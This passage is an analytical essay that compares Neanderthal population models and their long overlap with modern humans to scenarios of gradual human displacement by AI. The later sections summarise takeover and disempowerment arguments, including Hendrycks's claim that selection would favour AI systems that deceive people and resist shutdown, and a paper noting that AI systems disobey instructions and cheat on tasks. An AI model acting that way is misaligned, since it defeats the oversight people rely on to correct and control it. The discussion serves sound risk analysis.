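| High | 3 | 5% | about 2,000–3,000 | survive both cold periods |
| Middle | 2 | 2% | about 500–1,500 | survive both cold periods |
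| Low | 1 | 1% | about 100 | die out in 10% of runs; fall below 50 people in 60% |

The two cold periods followed Heinrich events, when masses of icebergs broke off into the North Atlantic. Most of the extinctions in the low scenario happened during the first, about 48,000 years ago. The second began about 41,150 years ago. In the middle scenario it reduced the Neanderthals from about 1,000 people to 600, and it almost halved the number of modern humans, which had reached nearly 1,700. Climate therefore strongly affected population size, but it killed off the Neanderthals only when there were very few of them to begin with.

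### Did the two populations meet?

Two news reports on the Cologne model say that Neanderthals and modern humans did not meet in most simulations: McCall's *New Models Reveal If Neanderthals and Modern Humans Ever Met* and Schreiber's *Climate driven model explores Neanderthal and modern human overlap in Iberia* (2025). Schreiber writes that the populations usually did not overlap enough to interact, but that in about 1% of runs, between 2% and 6% of the final population had ancestors from both groups. A third report, Nautilus' *Did Humans or Climate Push the Neanderthals Over the Edge?* (2025), presents this 1% as the model's estimate of the chance that the two groups mixed.

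The paper's main text does not give the share of runs in which the populations met. There, 1% is instead the probability of interbreeding that the team put into the model. The 2% to 6% describes the average size of the mixed population in two scenarios. In the middle scenario, about 200 people of mixed descent make up 6% of the total by the end, compared with fewer than 30, or less than 2%, in the low scenario.

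Even in the low scenario, Neanderthals die out in only a tenth of the runs. In most runs, then, both populations live in the study area at the same time, so if they do not meet, it is mainly because they live in different places. Neanderthals stay mostly near the coasts, while modern humans occupy south-western France and the Cantabrian region. The model places most of the mixing in Cantabria, but no fossil or genome from Iberia confirms that any took place.

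The simulated pace of modern human settlement varies greatly between regions. Modern humans reach Cantabria within about 500 years of arriving in south-western France, but they appear in north-western Portugal only around 40,000 years ago and near Madrid around 38,000 years ago. The cold and the poorer land of the interior hold the simulated population back for thousands of years, although a traveller could cover these distances in months.

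### The Cantabria model of Europe

In November 2026, researchers led by the University of Cantabria published a model of the whole continent in *Science Advances*. Marco Vidal-Cordasco and Ana Marín-Arroyo, who also worked on the comparison of sixteen regions, wrote the paper, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, with Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez. As in that comparison, the team estimated the available prey from climate data. They then allowed for competition from other predators and calculated how many people the land could feed. Simulated bands grew, moved, met and died out as that number varied across the continent and over time.

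Reports of the main result differ. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) says Neanderthals survived in 98% of simulations when modern human numbers stayed low. Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*, which quotes the paper at length, says they died out completely in less than 2% of simulations with climate change alone. The two figures probably describe the same result, and Discover's version is more likely to be right. If so, the 98% refers to a Europe with no modern humans, and doesn't show that Neanderthals could have lived indefinitely alongside a small modern human population.

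In the runs without modern humans, cold phases still emptied large areas as Neanderthals retreated to the south and west, but they could return when the climate improved. When the model included modern humans, they often occupied the empty land first, and the remaining Neanderthal bands became isolated from one another.

Under this mechanism, the pace of replacement depends partly on how often cold phases come. Suppose one comes every 1,500 years and the Neanderthals lose a third of their remaining territory each time. After three cold phases, or 4,500 years, they would still hold about 30% of their original territory. The simulated advance of modern humans was also uneven. According to Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), the first groups to arrive in Europe sometimes lost ground again.

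The paper's abstract reports that the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely, but it gives no duration for the replacement. In Europa Press' *La expansión del Homo sapiens y su interacción social*, Marín-Arroyo attributes the extinction to several processes that interacted over thousands of years. Accounts of the study disagree on when the Neanderthals disappeared. Infobae puts it at about 40,000 years ago, and Europa Press' *La Universidad de Sevilla participa en un estudio* puts it at about 35,000. If the overlap across the continent began 45,000 years ago, it would have lasted about 5,000 years by the first date or 10,000 by the second.

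The abstract also says that modern humans needed no selective advantage. Yet the universities involved report that modern humans could live at densities about 25% higher than Neanderthals could, especially in central and eastern Europe. *Вымирание неандертальцев*, a Russian news report with more detailed figures, gives an average difference of 35% and attributes it to lower energy needs and a different diet. A population that can feed more people on the same land has an advantage, even if its members are no better at surviving or raising children. The abstract's claim may refer to simulation runs in which the two populations were equal.

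### How the known dates shape the results

The two models use very different population densities. The Russian report gives about 19.8 modern humans per 100 square kilometres. If that is 35% above the Neanderthal density, the Neanderthal density was about 14.7, roughly 5 to 15 times the maximum densities in the Cologne scenarios. Genetic estimates vary too widely to settle which densities are more realistic. When Shao and colleagues scaled several of them down to Iberia, they got anywhere from 250 to 7,500 Neanderthals.

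Such choices can determine whether a simulated population survives. In the Cantabria model, Neanderthals with low birth rates had a 16% risk of extinction if their bands moved around a lot and a 98.2% risk if the bands were isolated. Archaeological finds don't directly show how often bands met, so researchers can't tell which of these risks is closer to the truth.

The Cologne team's high scenario matched the map of Neanderthal sites best, but the team rejected it as unlikely because such a resilient population would not have died out. They concluded that the truth lay between the middle and low scenarios. That is a reasonable way to estimate how many Neanderthals there were, but the model can't provide independent evidence of when they disappeared, because the team used their disappearance to help choose between the scenarios.

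The team also set the start of the overlap as an input, assuming that modern humans reached south-western France 42,500 years ago, when some Neanderthals were still alive in Iberia. In the middle scenario, Neanderthals survive until the end of the simulated period, 38,000 years ago, so the overlap lasts at least 4,500 years. If the team had assumed that modern humans arrived 1,000 years later, the overlap would have been about 1,000 years shorter.

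Sites left out of the model's inputs provide a fairer test. The Cologne team did not use Cardina in Portugal to train the model, but the high and middle scenarios still put Neanderthals there. The model also puts modern humans in central Spain by about 38,000 years ago, somewhat before the earliest accepted evidence, from Abrigo de la Malia, which dates to between 36,200 and 31,760 years ago. These results are encouraging for where people lived, but two sites are too few to test how long they stayed.

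Fotiadou and colleagues found a genetic decline that reached its minimum about 42,000 years ago, which allows a rough check on timing. In the middle Cologne scenario, the last large drop, which removes 40% of the population, comes only after 41,150 years ago. Neanderthals in Iberia may have declined later than those elsewhere in Europe, so the mismatch doesn't refute the model. But if the genetic curve also holds for Iberia, Neanderthals there were already close to their lowest numbers when modern humans arrived, and the low scenario is nearer the truth.

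## What a slow, patchy replacement implies for gradual displacement by AI

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humanity's future with the fate of species that humans have displaced. Few mention Neanderthals, and none seems to have drawn conclusions from the dates of their overlap with modern humans. Those dates are most relevant to scenarios in which AI displaces people slowly. They show that a population can disappear after living alongside its successors for thousands of years, but nobody can use them to estimate how likely displacement by AI is or how long it would take.

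### Comparisons with other species

The best-known comparison is the "second species" argument, which Richard Ngo named in *AGI safety from first principles*. In this argument, humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually do both better than people, and if they don't obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo's conclusion adds two conditions, that the systems pursue large, long-term goals and that those goals conflict with what people want. He thinks both are likely, because training often rewards pursuing goals and developers have inadequate tools for shaping them.

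AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* attributes human dominance over other animals, including the power to wipe them out, mainly to superior cognitive abilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an appeal to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and different rates of spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. In his scenario, companies check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years without mistakes. Later they give it vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose out to competitors. The systems that spread most would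 be those that deceive people and resist shutdown, even if nobody intended this. Hendrycks compares people's possible future to the position of gorillas and tigers, whose survival now depends entirely on humans.

The Day's *a new species prepares to be born* is one of the few works that discuss whether people can avoid the fate of the Neanderthals. It points out that people today have a global economy and enormous military power, but suggests that such a complex society may also be more fragile.

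*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and humans was a step from zero to one, which AI can't repeat. This objection to the usual animal examples has less force for Neanderthals, who made complex tools and were similar enough to modern humans to have children with them. Their disappearance suggests that a population can be replaced without being vastly inferior.

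The replacement of Neanderthals is also weak evidence for the second species argument, which attributes dominance to intelligence. Researchers have not established that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals, and in Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans replaced Neanderthals without any advantage.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt to seize power. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this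 dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. AI could reduce both shares. Companies would adopt it because their competitors had, because copying an AI costs far less than training a person, and because few of the taxes and rules on human labour apply to AI labour. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, which would make employers even more dependent on AI. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what people wanted.

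Something similar could happen to culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with that community. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most cultural material, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. People might welcome the change, since an AI companion can offer unlimited patience and affection.

States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

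These changes would reinforce one another. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would then find it harder to use one system to repair another.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps through a basic income or shares in companies, but they make fewer and fewer important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities, which could end in human extinction.

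The first outcome, a loss of influence, has little in common with the end of the Neanderthals, because the human population could stay the same or even grow. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America that flourish in some respects but remain marginal within modern states. They also compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live within a system they neither understand nor control.

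### Objections to the gradual scenario

One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work, but AI could eventually do that work too.

Another objection is that people would notice the problem and stop it. The reply is that anyone who resisted would be at a disadvantage. A company that insisted on human decisions, for example, might lose customers to a faster rival. This reply is persuasive for a single company but less so for a government that can impose the same rule on all companies in its market, although international competition would still put pressure on that government.

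*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A temporary halt would not refute these scenarios, just as the extinction of early modern human groups in Europe did not stop their successors from replacing the Neanderthals. But if AI permanently stopped improving while people were still better at many essential jobs, economies and states would continue to need them, and the scenarios' main mechanism would not operate fully.

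### The case for a much faster change

Other researchers think the change could be too fast for the Neanderthal comparison to be useful. In a September 2026 paper, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others argue that AI could speed up its own development until years of progress took months or less. GovAI summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

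Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI systems. Once AI could do their jobs, companies could run many copies in parallel, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would build better systems, which could do still more research. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the paper, cites its estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back.

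The paper also identifies several obstacles. AI systems still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes at least three months. At that rate, five weeks would not be enough to train even one new model. The estimate therefore depends on either much faster training or large improvements that don't require training a new model. According to the paper, the process has not yet begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it could.

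*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence as insufficient to forecast how the automation of AI research will develop. A fast change is possible, but its timing is very uncertain. It could also follow a slow one, if companies and governments had already handed many decisions to AI by the time AI research sped up.

### Long coexistence was not stability

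Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe for roughly 5,000 years, or about 180 generations, before the Neanderthals disappeared. This one case is enough to show that very long coexistence does not guarantee that two populations will continue to coexist.

The early failures of modern humans in Europe were a poor guide to what would happen when others arrived. By 44,000 years ago, some of the first to arrive had apparently died out, while Neanderthals had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years. An observer at the time would have had good reason to expect the Neanderthals to survive.

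The human share of national income has stayed stable through a century of new machines, but that may be an equally poor guide. None of those machines could do most kinds of mental work. If AI can, the conditions that kept the share stable will no longer hold.

The inference also holds with the overlap estimated for France and northern Spain, which is shorter than the estimate for the whole continent but still amounts to 50 to 100 generations.

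### Small advantages and visible changes

An advantage of about 0.31% a year would have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals within 3,000 years. Even at its fastest, this replacement would have changed modern humans' share of the population by less than four percentage points in 50 years. People without written records or censuses could hardly have noticed. The disappearance of a neighbouring band would not have seemed unusual either, because Neanderthal groups had often died out locally before.

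The same reasoning applies to AI only if displacement takes many lifetimes. Suppose AI's share of all work rose from 1% to 99% in 30 years, following the same kind of growth curve. Its advantage would have to be about 31% a year, a hundred times greater than in the Neanderthal example. AI's share would rise from 10% to 34% in five years, which is fast enough for people to notice.

People who notice AI gradually displacing them might still misjudge what it means. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged AI's effects by their pay would think it was helping them until shortly before it made them unnecessary. Economic growth could also hide a loss of influence, because people can become richer while making fewer important decisions. In this scenario, people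 would miss the danger however fast the change was, because they were watching the wrong measure.

Modern societies can measure more than wages and growth. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of their research that AI carries out and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. According to CSET, outsiders currently depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

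### Safety in one place

Neanderthals disappeared so unevenly that conditions in one region were a poor guide to the rest of Europe. A Neanderthal in a late refuge, as Murcia may have been, could have seen no sign of decline nearby, even after most of the population had gone. When Neanderthals disappeared early from one region, such as Cantabria, it did not mean that the whole population was about to disappear.

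AI use is also uneven, varying by industry and company as well as by place. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22% of US firms used AI at the end of July. Anthropic reported in June that its AI system, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. That share was a low single-digit percentage in January 2025, according to Exame.

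The 22% figure does not mean that AI does 22% of the work, because a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for only one task. Anthropic reported its own figure, and it has unusual expertise and a commercial interest in AI's success. Its figure also covers only writing code, which is one part of a programmer's job. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. The figures show that one workplace can change very quickly while most firms don't use AI, but they don't show whether the other firms will follow.

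Industries are more closely connected than Ice Age valleys were. A nurse whose job AI can't do could still be affected if other workers lost their incomes and could no longer pay taxes. But these connections can also help, since a government can tax a company that profits from AI and use the money to support workers elsewhere. Neanderthals in one valley had no comparable way of protecting those in another.

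### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference between the two cases is that people build AI and can decide how to use it, so they can prevent or limit their own displacement. GovAI, for example, proposes placing auditors inside AI companies, limiting how fast AI's abilities may grow and building in ways to shut down dangerous experiments. Neanderthals did not create modern humans, own them or make laws for them, and no Neanderthal band could have taken similar steps to slow the growth of the modern human population.

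Whether they will depends on who makes the decisions. The owners of an AI company may profit from replacing workers who have no say. Hendrycks thinks competition would push companies and armies to hand over control even if they knew the risks, though he accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Making every AI obey its designers would not be enough, because an obedient AI can still make human workers unnecessary.

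The timescale doesn't apply to AI either. Modern humans needed decades to raise each new generation. Even at 5% a year, the highest growth rate in the Cologne model, their population would have taken about 14 years to double. A company can double the number of copies of an AI within hours if it has enough computing power.

Hendrycks suggests counting generations instead of years, since natural selection works through generations and several generations of AI could pass within minutes. But this doesn't give a usable timescale, because the result depends on what counts as a generation. If every new large model counts and takes three months to train, 180 generations would take 45 years. If every self-revision counts and an AI revises itself once a minute, 180 generations would take three hours. Displacement also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and governments respond, so neither figure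 is a forecast.

One case can't provide a general rate or probability either. To estimate how often a population dies out after a similar one arrives, researchers would need many comparable cases, including some in which both survived. People discuss the Neanderthals partly because they disappeared, so using them as the example biases the comparison toward extinction. Researchers also disagree about how long this replacement took and what caused it.

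We can't tell from the dates alone why the Neanderthals disappeared. Over a 2,000-year overlap, modern humans could have outcompeted them or gradually absorbed them. Neanderthal numbers could also have fallen because of cold or chance, with modern humans moving into the land they left empty. The cause may have differed by region.

If competition was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, the case lends some support to the warnings of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues about AI. If the Neanderthals declined independently of modern humans, their disappearance is not an example of displacement. Interbreeding left some Neanderthal DNA in people alive today, but absorption has no close equivalent with AI, because people and AI systems can't have children together.
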